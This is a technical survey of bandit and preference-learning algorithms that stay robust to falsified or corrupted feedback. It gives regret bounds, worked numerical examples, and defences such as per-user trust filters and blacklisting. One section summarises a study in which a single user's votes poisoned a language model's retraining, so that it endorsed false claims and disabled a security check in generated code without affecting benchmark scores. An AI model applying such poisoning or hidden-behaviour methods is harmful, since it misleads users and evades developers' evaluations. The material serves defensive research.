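Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the model. Each action has a fixed average loss that the learner doesn't know. The gap Δ(a) is the difference between the average loss of action a and that of the best action. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each action.
2. Chance determines the true loss ℓₜ(a) of every action.
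3. The adversary, who knows the probabilities, the true losses and all earlier rounds, replaces the true losses with reported losses rₜ(a).
4. The learner draws an action and observes its reported loss.

The budget limits the sum of the largest change in each round:

Σₜ maxₐ |rₜ(a) − ℓₜ(a)| ≤ C.

If all ratings are thumbs up or thumbs down, C caps the number of rounds with a false rating. At C = 0 the losses are purely random, and at C = T the adversary controls all of them.

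The bounds depend on when the adversary moves and on whether regret counts true or reported losses. In the protocol above, the adversary moves before the learner draws an action. In other versions, it sees the action first and uses its budget only to change that action's loss. Lykouris and colleagues mainly count reported losses, while Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that only performance on genuine feedback matters for click fraud and fake reviews.

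If the adversary moves first, the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, because falsification can change the learner's total loss and the best action's total loss by at most C each. EXP3's expected regret on the true losses is therefore at most √(2KT ln K) + 2C. But EXP3's guarantee is of order √T even if every report is true, whereas algorithms designed for random losses achieve regret of order log T. The aim is to keep regret of order log T when C is small without failing badly when C is large.

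### How a few false ratings mislead a learner

A common method for random losses tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops any action that looks clearly worse than another. After n tries of an action, it puts a margin of

w = √(ln(2KT/δ)/n)

on either side of that action's average loss. It drops the action when the resulting interval lies entirely above that of some other action. If all reports are true, the best action survives with probability at least 1 − δ, and the regret is of order Σₐ log T/Δ(a), where the sum leaves out the best action.

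Suppose detailed answers fail 30% of the time and brief ones 50%, so the gap is 0.2. The assistant will answer a million questions and uses δ = 0.05. At the start, the adversary reports every detailed answer as a failure and every brief one as a success. After 73 answers of each kind, w is just under 0.5 and the two intervals no longer overlap, so the assistant drops detailed answers and gives brief ones in all the remaining rounds. The adversary has falsified only about 88 of the 146 ratings, since the rest were accurate, but the assistant's regret is about 200,000.

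The number of false ratings needed grows only with log T, because the method bases an irreversible decision on a short initial phase. If C is known, widening the margin w protects the learner. False reports can change an average over n ratings by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to w. With C = 100, there is a 95% probability that the assistant in the example gives at most about 10,900 brief answers before it drops them and that its regret is at most about 2,200.

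Lykouris and colleagues show that the regret of this method is at most of order Σₐ (log T + C)/Δ(a). *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) improves this to KC + Σₐ log T/Δ(a), so a small gap no longer magnifies the effect of C. Both bounds require the learner to know a limit on C in advance, and the learner's caution adds to its regret even if nobody lies.

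### Parallel learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues remove the need to know C by running about log₂ T copies of the elimination method, or 20 copies for a million rounds. In each round the learner picks copy j with probability 2^(−j), uses only that copy to choose an action, and updates only that copy with the rating. The adversary must falsify the ratings before it knows which copy will be picked, so copy j receives only about 2^(−j) of the falsification. With C = 100, copy 7 is used in about one round out of 128 and receives less than one false rating on average.

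Fast copies, which move often, reach a decision early, but false feedback can easily make that decision wrong. To correct them, the learner applies each elimination by a slower copy to all faster ones. If a fast copy has wrongly dropped detailed answers and a slower copy then drops brief ones, the fast copy has no actions left. The learner then takes its action from the fastest copy that still has one.

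A reliable copy may take a long time to correct the others. If copy 7 needs n observations to drop a bad action, it takes about 128n rounds to collect them, and copies that the adversary has misled may choose the bad action throughout. The worst-case regret is therefore of order KC Σₐ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithmic factors. When C = 0, the regret is only a logarithmic factor worse than the ordinary elimination method's.

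### Re-estimating instead of eliminating

Gupta and colleagues replace this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an action. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. After each epoch, it estimates every action's gap using only that epoch's ratings. In the next epoch, it takes each action a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². An action with an estimated gap of 0.2 therefore gets a quarter as many tries as one with an estimated gap of 0.1.

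BARBAR chooses actions at random within an epoch, so the adversary can't target the few rounds that try a particular action. In an epoch of N rounds, a total falsification of C shifts an action's average by at most about 2C/N beyond the usual noise. With two styles, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the first epoch has about 18,000 rounds. A hundred false ratings can then shift an average by about 0.01, which hardly matters when the gap is 0.2.

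An adversary with a larger budget can ruin the estimates of a whole epoch. In the proof, however, the effect of one epoch's falsification on the gap estimates shrinks by a factor of eight with each later epoch, while the number of rounds affected grows by a factor of only four. The extra regret therefore adds up to order C for each action, and the total regret is of order KC + Σₐ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithmic factors.

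BARBAR can't avoid the factor K. Suppose one action never fails and the others always do, but the adversary makes the good action appear to fail throughout a long epoch. All K actions now look equally good, so BARBAR takes each equally often in the next epoch. That epoch is about K times as long as the falsified one, and BARBAR takes bad actions in all but 1/K of it.

A product and a sum differ greatly when the gaps are small. Gupta and colleagues consider gaps of √(K/T), which are the hardest to detect. With gaps of that size, ten actions and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, BARBAR's regret stays on the same order as it would be without falsification until C reaches about 316. The bound for the parallel copies exceeds the number of rounds once C reaches about 32.

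### Damage that no learner can avoid

Regret on the true losses must sometimes be at least C/2. Suppose one style never fails and the other always does, and the adversary reports success for both in the first C rounds. The learner can't tell which style is which during these rounds, so in one of the two possible cases it uses the bad style at least half the time on average. This argument, due to Lykouris and colleagues, holds even if the learner knows C.

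Regret on the reported losses doesn't count those hidden failures, so a lower bound for it needs a different argument. If a learner's regret is of order log T when all reports are true, it can take a worse action at most order log T times. So for some C, it takes that action only a few times between rounds C and 3C. The adversary makes the action look worse by Δ until round C and then stops interfering, after which the action is better by Δ. The learner tries it too rarely to be sure of noticing the change. By avoiding the action, the learner gained at most about 1.1ΔC before round C, but it loses about 1.9ΔC between rounds C and 3C. Its regret is therefore of order C with at least constant probability.

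A learner can avoid this second bound by exploring more, but it gives up logarithmic regret on honest feedback. EXP3's regret on the reported losses stays of order √T for every C. True regret can still be high because, as Gupta and colleagues explain, a learner can do badly on the honest rounds and offset this with negative regret on the falsified ones.

### One algorithm for random and adversarial losses

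Tsallis-INF, described earlier as an alternative to EXP3, has regret of order √(KT) against any adversary and log T against random losses. Zimmert and Seldin show that it also adapts to every level of falsification in between, without knowing C. Let R be its expected regret on the reported losses. Their proof combines two inequalities, in which the sums run over all rounds and all actions except the best. Apart from smaller terms,

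R ≤ B Σₜ Σₐ √(pₜ(a)/t) and R ≥ Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a) pₜ(a) − 2C,

where pₜ(a) is the probability of action a and B is a constant. The upper bound comes from the algorithm and holds for any losses. The lower bound comes from the environment: taking worse actions must increase the regret, except for the amount that falsification can hide.

For any λ > 0, we can write R as (1 + λ)R − λR and apply the upper bound to the first part and the lower bound to the second. Each action then contributes (1 + λ)B√(p/t) − λΔp in round t. Whatever p is, this is at most (1 + λ)²B²/(4λΔt). Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T,

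R ≤ (1 + λ)²B²/(4λ) · Σₐ (1 + ln T)/Δ(a) + 2λC.

Setting λ = 1 gives a bound of order Σₐ log T/Δ(a) + C. When C is large, a smaller λ gives a better bound, of order √(C Σₐ log T/Δ(a)). Because λ appears only in the proof, the algorithm needs no estimate of C.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved that this square-root dependence on C is optimal under full feedback and nearly optimal under bandit feedback. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, reduced the logarithmic factor and showed that the bound rises smoothly to √(KT) as C grows. With two styles and a gap of 0.2, the bound reaches √(KT) when C is on the order of a fifth of all rounds.

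A bound of order √C is consistent with the lower bound of order C for regret on reported losses, because the √C bound limits only the average regret over many runs. In some runs the learner misses the change and has regret of order C, and in others its regret may be negative. Lykouris and colleagues therefore prefer bounds that hold with high probability.

Tsallis-INF's expected regret is at most 2C higher on the true losses than on the corrupted ones, so it is of order C + Σₐ log T/Δ(a). This removes the factor K that multiplies C in BARBAR's bound, at least for expected regret. The proof also requires a single best action, although ties did not hurt performance in Zimmert and Seldin's experiments. Wang and colleagues cite a later algorithm for this model whose bound also adds C instead of KC.

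For the assistant with two styles, a gap of 0.2 and C = 100, Zimmert and Seldin's bound limits true regret to about 1,300 over a million rounds, compared with about 1,870 for EXP3's bound. Over a hundred million rounds, the bounds are about 1,600 and 16,900.

The table compares the methods when the adversary moves first. S stands for Σₐ 1/Δ(a). The last column assumes C = 100 and ten styles, nine of them 0.2 worse than the best. All entries leave out constants and logarithms.

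| Method | Must know C | Regret on true losses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider margins | Yes | KC + S | 1,045 |
| Parallel copies | No | (KC + 1)S | 45,045 |
| BARBAR | No | KC + S | 1,045 |
| Tsallis-INF (expected regret) | No | C + S | 145 |
| Lower bound on the effect of C | – | C | 100 |

### When the adversary sees the action first

A person normally sees an answer before rating it. Wang and colleagues call falsifying feedback after seeing the chosen action an attack. The attacker uses up budget only on the reports it changes, and choosing actions at random no longer hides them from it. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) even lets the attacker see the random noise in each reward before deciding what to report. The parallel copies, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF all depend on random draws that the adversary can't see, so their guarantees don't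 carry over to attacks.

With K styles to choose from, an attacker that sees which one the assistant used before falsifying the rating can do up to K times as much damage with the same budget. Suppose one of ten styles never fails, the others always do, and the attacker can falsify 100 ratings. The attacker reports a failure whenever the assistant uses the good style. After 500 rounds, all reported as failures, the assistant can have used at most five styles 100 times or more. If the good style was equally likely to be any of the ten, there is at least a one-half probability that the assistant used it fewer than 100 times, in which case more than 400 of the 500 answers truly failed. An attacker that had to move first would use up its budget after 100 rounds, because it would have to falsify the good style's rating in every round, whether or not the assistant used that style.

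Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can always force regret of order KC. The elimination method with wider margins matches this bound, so a learner that knows C can do about as well as possible. The method is deterministic, and it does no worse when the attacker sees its actions.

A learner that doesn't know C is much more vulnerable. If its regret is R when all reports are true, an attacker can make its regret linear by falsifying reports by a total of order R. A learner with low regret soon stops taking actions that look bad, so the attacker rarely has to falsify the losses of those actions. This is why Ma and Zhou's attacker can steer EXP3 to a chosen action in almost every round with a sublinear amount of falsification.

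This doesn't contradict EXP3's regret theorem, which concerns only the reported losses. True and reported regret can differ by far more than 2C because the attacker's budget C doesn't count the false reports it would have made if EXP3 had chosen other actions. If it did, steering EXP3 away from an action that is better by 0.2 would require a C of at least about T/10.

A learner that doesn't know C therefore has to choose between low regret without an attack and robustness to a large one. Wang and colleagues prove that any guarantee of the form T^α + C^β, with α between ½ and 1, must have β of at least 1/α. They give one algorithm with regret of order √(KT) + KC² and another with expected regret of order √(KC) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For ten actions and a million rounds, again leaving out constants, the first bound is about 3,200 without an attack and becomes useless at C ≈ 316,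 where it reaches the number of rounds. The second is about 32,000 at C = 1 but stays below the number of rounds until C ≈ 1,000.

When each action is a vector of d features and its reward is a linear function of them, an attack adds regret of order dC. Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order d√T + dC when the reward function stays fixed. If an adversary can also change the function every round, the best bound until recently was √(d³T) + dC, and it was an open question whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu answered it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. With 16 features, 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the new bound lowers the part that doesn't depend on C from about 64,000 to about 10,500, ignoring constants. The bound holds with high probability, and its dependence on C matches a known lower bound.

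### Falsified comparisons

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies dueling bandits in which preferences follow a fixed rule but an adversary may falsify the reported winner. In the earlier dueling bandit setting, the adversary could set preferences freely but had to report them truthfully. The paper is motivated by language models trained on human comparisons, which malicious raters could falsify to promote harmful answers.

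In each round the learner sees a question and shows two answers. Every answer has d known features, and its quality is an unknown linear function of them. The user prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(quality of a − quality of b), where σ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. The adversary sees the pair and the user's true preference, and can reverse the preference in up to C rounds. Regret measures how much worse both answers are than the best one in true quality.

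The algorithm estimates the quality function from all past comparisons but gives less weight to those about which it was most uncertain. If two answers differ in a feature that the learner has rarely tested, a false reply can shift the estimate a lot because few other replies contradict it. A larger C lowers the maximum influence of such a comparison. The learner still explores because it adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated quality when it chooses the next pair.

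If the learner knows C, its regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on σ. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With ten features and a million rounds, the two terms are equal at C = 1,000, so reversing one comparison in a thousand roughly doubles the bound. The problem is easier when the adversary has to act before it sees the pair. For K items without features, Di and colleagues list an earlier algorithm by Saha and Gaillard whose regret increases by only order C when feedback is falsified.

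If C is unknown, the learner has to guess a limit on it. With a limit of √T, the regret bound keeps the order d√T it has without falsification, and holds as long as the adversary reverses at most √T comparisons. If the adversary reverses more, the regret may be linear. Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can be nearly optimal with honest feedback and also keep sublinear regret when C is of order √T or more.

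The constant that depends on σ can be large because both terms of the bound are divided by κ, the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in quality. On the logistic curve, the slope is 0.25 for two equally good answers but about 0.018 for answers whose qualities differ by 4. If that is the largest possible difference, dividing by κ multiplies the bound by about 57. A second algorithm estimates the slope separately for each pair, which removes κ from the √T term but not from the term with C, because the adversary can save its reversals for comparisons whose outcome was almost certain.

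### Users who make fewer mistakes over time

False comparisons may also come from honest users who don't yet know their own tastes. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such users improve with experience. In round t, a user's error in judging the difference in utility between two options is at most of order t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The errors can otherwise be arbitrary, and their total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the largest possible error is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000.

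Improving users may be no easier to learn from than an adversary who can lie at any time. Cheng and colleagues prove that regret with improving users is at least of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. Earlier work gives comparable lower bounds for arbitrary falsification with the same total. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint, because the earlier bounds concern different sets of actions and utilities.

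A simplified case with one feature and direct ratings shows why small errors are enough. The learner picks a number a between −β and β, and its utility is θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β. The best choice is a = θ. If the user's error is −θa, the learner sees only −a²/2 plus noise in both cases, so it can't learn the sign of θ. Its average regret over the two cases is therefore at least β²/2 per round. The error never exceeds β², so we can set β² to T^(ρ−1), the error limit in the last round. The total regret is then at least T^ρ/2, or about 15,800 for ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds.

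Each of the d features can add a similar amount, which gives the factor d. A comparison whose outcome depends linearly on the difference in utility is no more informative than a direct rating, so the bound also holds for such comparisons. Cheng and colleagues also prove the bound for linear utilities, which answers a question left open by earlier work on users who learn.

Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves down on all sides of a single best option. In each round, the algorithm asks the user to compare its current choice with a nearby option in a random direction, and uses the answers to move towards higher utility. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger. In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, its regret grew at an estimated rate below T^ρ for values of ρ from 0.5 up to 1.

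If errors don't shrink and the learner doesn't know their total, step size again involves a trade-off, because smaller steps tolerate more error but make regret grow faster when users are honest. With steps suited to honest users, RoSMID's regret is of order √T without errors and remains sublinear as long as the total error grows more slowly than T^(3/4). This is more than the √T that Di and colleagues' algorithm can tolerate, but in RoSMID's model errors shift utilities instead of reversing answers, and the utility curves towards a peak. It remains an open question whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order d√T + dT^ρ against arbitrary errors in this model.

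### Learning from what people choose

Falsification does less harm when the feedback is the option a person picks from everything available. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that recommends an option in each round and then sees which one the person takes. The learner doesn't know C, the number of rounds in which the person's choice isn't the best by their own fixed criterion. Measuring regret against the best choices instead of the actual ones adds at most about C to it. For certain combinatorial sets of options, the paper obtains a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T.

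*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) bounds regret by 14dR + 6C, where d is the number of features and R is the scale of the problem. It counts a choice as corrupted only if the person's own criterion ranks it below the learner's recommendation. With d = 10, R = 1 and C = 20, regret is at most 260, however many rounds there are. The learner needs an upper limit on C to set its step size, but halving the usual step size makes it robust to corruption of order dR without that limit. The bound's growth with C is the best possible up to a constant factor.

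## Crowds in which some users are dishonest

When many people's feedback trains a single system, one dishonest user can change how it behaves for everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Zephyr, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and vote on replies but couldn't write the replies or edit the training data directly. The attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and gave those replies a thumbs up. The experimenters then retrained the model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary dataset.

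Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards in up to 65%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The retrained model also switched off a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for a set of coding tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the attack.

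The attack was less effective when the questions about the animal and the news were open-ended, and the model mostly kept to its original answers. Even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 pieces of feedback, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. A second training method, direct preference optimisation, also reduced the effect, to 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues tested small open models, not a commercial product with its own safeguards.

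Honest votes did little to dilute the false ones. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news in 73% of questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract them. A service therefore can't count on an honest majority, but it knows which account cast each vote, information that a corruption budget doesn't include. Here, all the false votes come from one account.

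### Regret over an unknown honest set

Christiano builds a model around this information. There are N users, and in each round the learner knows which one it is serving. It also has a set X of experts, where an expert is a candidate rule for choosing an action, such as "recommend the merchant with the fewest returns". The learner picks an action aₜ for user uₜ, who then reports a loss. Some unknown set H of users report honestly, and the others may report anything. Regret counts only the rounds that serve H:

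regret on H = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x), with both sums over the rounds where uₜ is in H.

Here ℓₜ(x) is the expected loss of following expert x. The learner doesn't know H, so the bound has to hold for every possible H at once. The learner therefore never has to decide who is honest. The guarantee also covers any group of users with similar tastes, even if everyone else is honest too.

Running a separate learner for each user could protect honest users, but then nobody would benefit from anyone else's experience. Under full feedback, the total regret of these separate learners is of order √(NT ln|X|). Christiano's algorithm pools the data and has regret of order √(T(ln|X| + m)), where m is the number of users outside H. With 1,000 users, 50 of them dishonest, and 1,024 experts, N ln|X| is about 6,930 and ln|X| + m is about 57. Ignoring constants, pooling makes the regret about eleven times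 smaller.

### How experts learn whom to ignore

Ideally, each expert would sit out the rounds with dishonest users, so that those users' reports couldn't affect its weight. Earlier work had shown how to learn from experts that sometimes sit out, or "sleep". The learner chooses only among awake experts and treats a sleeping expert's loss as equal to the learner's own, so sleeping doesn't change an expert's weight. No expert can then do much better than the learner over the rounds when that expert is awake.

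Christiano gives each expert a small learning algorithm, called a filter, that controls when the expert sleeps. Another option would be to create a copy of every expert for every possible set H, awake only for the users in that set. The regret bound would be good, because regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, but 1,000 users have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, which is too many copies to run. In each round, the filter of expert x sets a number zₜ(x) between 0 (asleep) and 1 (awake), based on what the user has reported before. Let rₜ(x) be the loss of expert x minus the learner's expected loss. The filter is designed to make Σ zₜ(x) rₜ(x) as small as possible, which means keeping x awake for users with whom x does better than the learner.

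Two inequalities then give the result. The filter does nearly as well as if it had been awake exactly for H:

Σₜ zₜ(x) rₜ(x) ≤ Σ_{uₜ in H} rₜ(x) + (regret of the filter).

No expert does much better than the learner while awake:

−Σₜ zₜ(x) rₜ(x) ≤ (regret against sleeping experts).

Adding them removes the terms with zₜ(x) and leaves

−Σ_{uₜ in H} rₜ(x) ≤ (regret of the filter) + (regret against sleeping experts).

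The left side is the learner's regret against x on the rounds of H.

Suppose expert A recommends good merchants, and expert B recommends a merchant who pays for reviews. The paid reviewers report high losses for A and low losses for B. A's filter soon puts A to sleep in their rounds, so the reviewers can no longer lower A's weight. B is then the only expert awake in those rounds, so the learner follows B and has the same loss. Further praise therefore doesn't raise B's weight. When honest customers arrive, A is awake, and it gains weight whenever the learner follows B and the customer reports a bad purchase.

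### The bandit bound

With bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate each expert's loss by importance weighting, and the estimates vary greatly if it rarely takes the actions that the expert recommends. Christiano's algorithm compensates by lowering each expert's estimated loss in proportion to this variation. The expected regret on H is then

O(ηST + (log|X| + R(H))/η).

Here η is the learning rate, S is the number of actions (K in earlier sections), T is the number of rounds, and |X| is the number of experts. R(H) measures how hard it is for a filter to single out H, and the O omits a constant factor. With the best η, the regret is of order √(ST(log|X| + R(H))).

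The compensation applies only while an expert is awake, so the filter's own error must also count only those rounds. Christiano calls such a filter strongly competitive. Its regret is at most η Σₜ zₜrₜ² + R(H)/η, while a weakly competitive filter has the larger term η Σₜ rₜ². (The theorem's statement cites the weaker condition by mistake, but the proof needs the stronger one.)

The simplest strongly competitive filter starts by assuming that each user is honest with probability θ and updates its trust in each user separately. If H contains h users,

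R(H) = h ln(1/θ) + (N − h) ln(1/(1 − θ)).

With 1,000 users, 950 of them honest, and θ = 0.95, R(H) is about 199. For 20 actions, 1,024 experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 64,000, or 0.064 per round, ignoring constants. Separate learners would have a bound of about 372,000.

Each user outside H adds about 3 to R(H), however often they vote. With full feedback, this filter's bound also depends on the number of honest users' rounds instead of T. An attacker who casts 200 votes from one account can then raise the bound no more than one who casts two. This doesn't make Zephyr safe, because the theorem covers choosing among fixed rules, not retraining a neural network. An attacker can also open 200 accounts, each of which adds about 3 to R(H).

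### Using a graph of who knows whom

Fake accounts are easy to create, but getting honest people to befriend them is harder. Christiano uses this difference when the service has a graph of its users' friendships. Suppose every user has g friends, and let α be the probability that a randomly chosen user is in H and a random friend of theirs is not. With full feedback, the loss from finding H falls to order N(α + (ln g)/g).

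| Filter | R(H), up to constants | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone at first | N − h | Full |
| Assumes honesty with probability θ | h ln(1/θ) + (N − h) ln(1/(1 − θ)) | Full or bandit |
| Uses the friendship graph | N(α + (ln g)/g) | Full |

The filter uses evidence about one user to update its trust in that user's friends. It can't store a probability for every possible set H, so it stores a matrix of probabilities for pairs of users, such as the probability that both are honest. The matrix only has to be positive semidefinite, which a computer can check efficiently. Every real distribution over sets produces such a matrix, but the filter's matrix need not come from one.

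Suppose a service has a million accounts, half of them fake, each account has 1,000 friends, and α is 0.001. R(H) is 500,000 without the graph and about 7,900 with it, ignoring constants. The real gain is smaller because Christiano's proof multiplies the term (ln g)/g by at least 16, and with only a few dozen friends per account there is no gain. Some dependence on g is unavoidable, because if the users form separate clusters of g friends and only one member of each cluster uses the service, the learner gains no information from the friendships.

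The graph filter is only weakly competitive, so it doesn't work with the bandit theorem. Christiano sees no statistical reason why a graph shouldn't also help under bandit feedback, but he leaves open how to compute such a filter efficiently.

### Why pooling can't help at first

Christiano also proves that with bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee anything useful for every H in the first NS/2 rounds. Suppose each of the N users takes part in S/2 of these rounds. For every pair of a user and an action, the adversary tosses a fair coin to set the loss to 0 or 1. The action keeps that loss for that user until the learner chooses it for them once. After that, it always costs them 1. (Christiano's text gives a loss of 0 for repeated actions, but then a learner could repeat one action and lose almost nothing.)

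In each round, the learner either tries an action new to the user, with an expected loss of 1/2, or repeats an earlier one, with a loss of 1. Its expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 per round, whatever it has learned from other users.

Each user receives at most S/2 different actions, so the average action goes to at most half of the users, and there is some action a* that at least half of the users never received. For these users, the loss of a* is still the original coin toss, which the learner has never seen. Let H be the users for whom that toss gave a loss of 0. This is about half of them, so H contains at least about N/4 users. Over all of H's rounds, a* has a total loss of 0, while the learner loses about half the time.

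With 1,000 users and 20 actions, this lasts for 10,000 rounds, or ten per user. H then has about 250 members and 2,500 rounds, and the learner's loss in those rounds is about 1,250. Even if the users whom a* missed were the luckiest half of all users with their other actions, the learner's expected loss on H would be at least about 940.

The proof doesn't require any user to lie. The users outside H have different losses, and the learner can't tell whose experience is relevant to whom. However, the adversary is adaptive, and the theorem concerns ordinary regret, which holds the losses fixed as they occurred. If the learner had actually given a* to everyone in H in every round, they would have had a loss of 1 from the second round on.

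After S/2 rounds, a user learning alone could have tried half of the actions, so pooling is not guaranteed to help until users could have learned a good deal by themselves. This matters less when there are few actions. If there are many complicated rules but the only actions are to recommend a product or not, then S is 2 and the NS/2 rounds are one per user. Pooling can also help sooner when most users belong to H, since R(H) is then much smaller than N.

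### When honest users share the same tastes

Stronger guarantees are possible if one user's experience predicts another's. In Awerbuch and Kleinberg's 2005 model, every honest user has the same expected loss from a given action at a given time. Christiano notes that their regret bounds are better than his, and his lower bound shows that such bounds require an assumption of this kind. He considers the assumption strong, because a hostile merchant could treat some honest customers well and others badly.

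Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, also assume shared tastes. In their model, n honest agents face the same K actions with the same fixed success rates, like diners choosing among a city's restaurants. Each honest agent has a few permanent actions to try and some temporary ones, and at least one agent's permanent set includes the best action. At intervals, each honest agent asks a randomly chosen agent for a recommendation and tries it in place of its worst temporary action. Honest agents recommend the action they currently use most, and m malicious agents recommend anything they like.

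Without malicious agents, the best action spreads through the group, and no agent has to explore all K actions. A single malicious agent that recommends actions at random can remove this advantage. Every honest agent keeps receiving its recommendations, and so eventually has to test every bad action thoroughly. If all bad actions are worse than the best by Δ, each honest agent's regret is again of order K log T/Δ, as if it were learning alone, no matter how many honest agents there are.

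Vial and colleagues solve this by having agents blacklist bad advisers for longer and longer periods. Each agent divides time into phases. If it tries a recommended action and that action isn't the one it uses most in the next phase, phase j, it ignores the adviser until, for example, phase j². If a recommendation fails this test in phase 10, the agent ignores the adviser until phase 100, and another failure then extends the blacklisting to phase 10,000. Honest agents make most of their mistakes early, when they have little data, so their blacklisting soon ends and they can still help spread the best action.

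The regret from testing a bad action grows with the logarithm of the time, and squaring the time doubles its logarithm. Each bad recommendation from the same adviser therefore adds about twice as much regret as the one before, and the total is only a few times the regret from the last one. Each honest agent's regret is of order (m + K/n) log T/Δ. With K = 100 actions, n = 50 honest agents and m = 5 malicious ones, m + K/n is 7, compared with 100 for an agent on its own. The bound holds even if the malicious agents work together, see everything the honest ones do, or give good advice for a while to gain trust.

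Blacklisting depends on honest users sharing tastes. If two honest diners like different restaurants, a sincere recommendation looks like a malicious one. Christiano's experts similarly evaluate users by whether their reports agree with an expert's record, but his guarantee doesn't require users outside H to have any particular tastes.

### Deciding whom to deal with

So far, the learner has looked for one good rule. A marketplace also has to judge thousands of separate merchants. Christiano models this as a series of go/no-go decisions. In each round, a user meets a merchant, and the learner decides whether they should deal with each other. If they do, the learner sees a loss between −1 (a benefit) and 1 (a harm). If they don't, the loss is 0 and the learner sees nothing. This resembles apple tasting, except that some users may lie about their losses.

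The benchmark is the lowest total loss the honest users could have had by dealing only with one fixed set of merchants. Minimising the total reported loss of all users would again fail to protect the honest ones.

Christiano's algorithm instead considers proposals for changing its current behaviour. Each proposal names a group of users and merchants. Under the proposal, users in the group would deal with all the merchants in the group and no others, and everyone else's decisions would stay unchanged. An online learner spreads probability over the proposals, again using a matrix of pairs because there are too many groups to list.

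Suppose that for a particular user and merchant, the mixture of proposals sets the decision to "deal" with probability 0.3, sets it to "don't deal" with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The algorithm then lets them deal with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This is a fixed point, because applying the proposals to it gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. The mixture therefore changes nothing and can't reduce anyone's loss. Since the online learner has low regret, no single proposal would have reduced the loss by much either, including the one that names exactly the honest users and the merchants that are best for them.

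To learn about merchants it would otherwise avoid, the algorithm also lets each deal go ahead with probability at least η. Its regret on H is at most of order

ηT + N/η²,

where N now counts users and merchants together. The best choice is η = (N/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order N^(1/3) T^(2/3). If N is 1,000 and there are a million rounds, η is 0.1 and the bound is about 100,000, ignoring constants. So at least a tenth of all offers go through, however bad the merchant's record.

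Christiano's lower bound is of order √(NT). It comes from a case in which a single user meets all the merchants in turn and every loss is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Every learner then has an expected total loss of 0. But in hindsight, about half of the merchants gave the user a net benefit by luck, and dealing only with those would have brought a total benefit of about 0.4√(NT). In the example, this is about 12,600, well below the upper bound. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Christiano expects that a better learner for pairs could improve the dependence on η.

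The same algorithm can decide which users of a peer-to-peer network should deal with each other. The honest users then do nearly as well as if they had dealt only among themselves. However, the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, which takes more than quadratic time in the number of users. It also limits only the harm per dishonest user, so enough of them can still do great harm together. Christiano suggests compensating for this harm by charging every user an entry fee and sharing out the proceeds, but he doesn't work out such a scheme.

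### Raters who want to change the result

Many raters of a shared model may exaggerate their preferences to make it suit them, without being hostile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for language models and other systems that learn from human comparisons. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers, and the learner then chooses a final policy. A rater's true value for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's d features. The goal is to choose the policy with the highest average value across raters.

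Suppose two raters are judging two possible answers, the first with features (½, ½) and the second with features (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, both with weight 1. If both are honest, the learner picks the first answer, which is worth ½ to each. But rater 1 can falsely report a weight of −1 on the second feature, which cancels rater 2's weight and makes the learner pick the second answer. Rater 1's value then rises to ¾, rater 2's falls to 0, and the average falls from ½ to ⅜.

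Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single rater can make the policy learned by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

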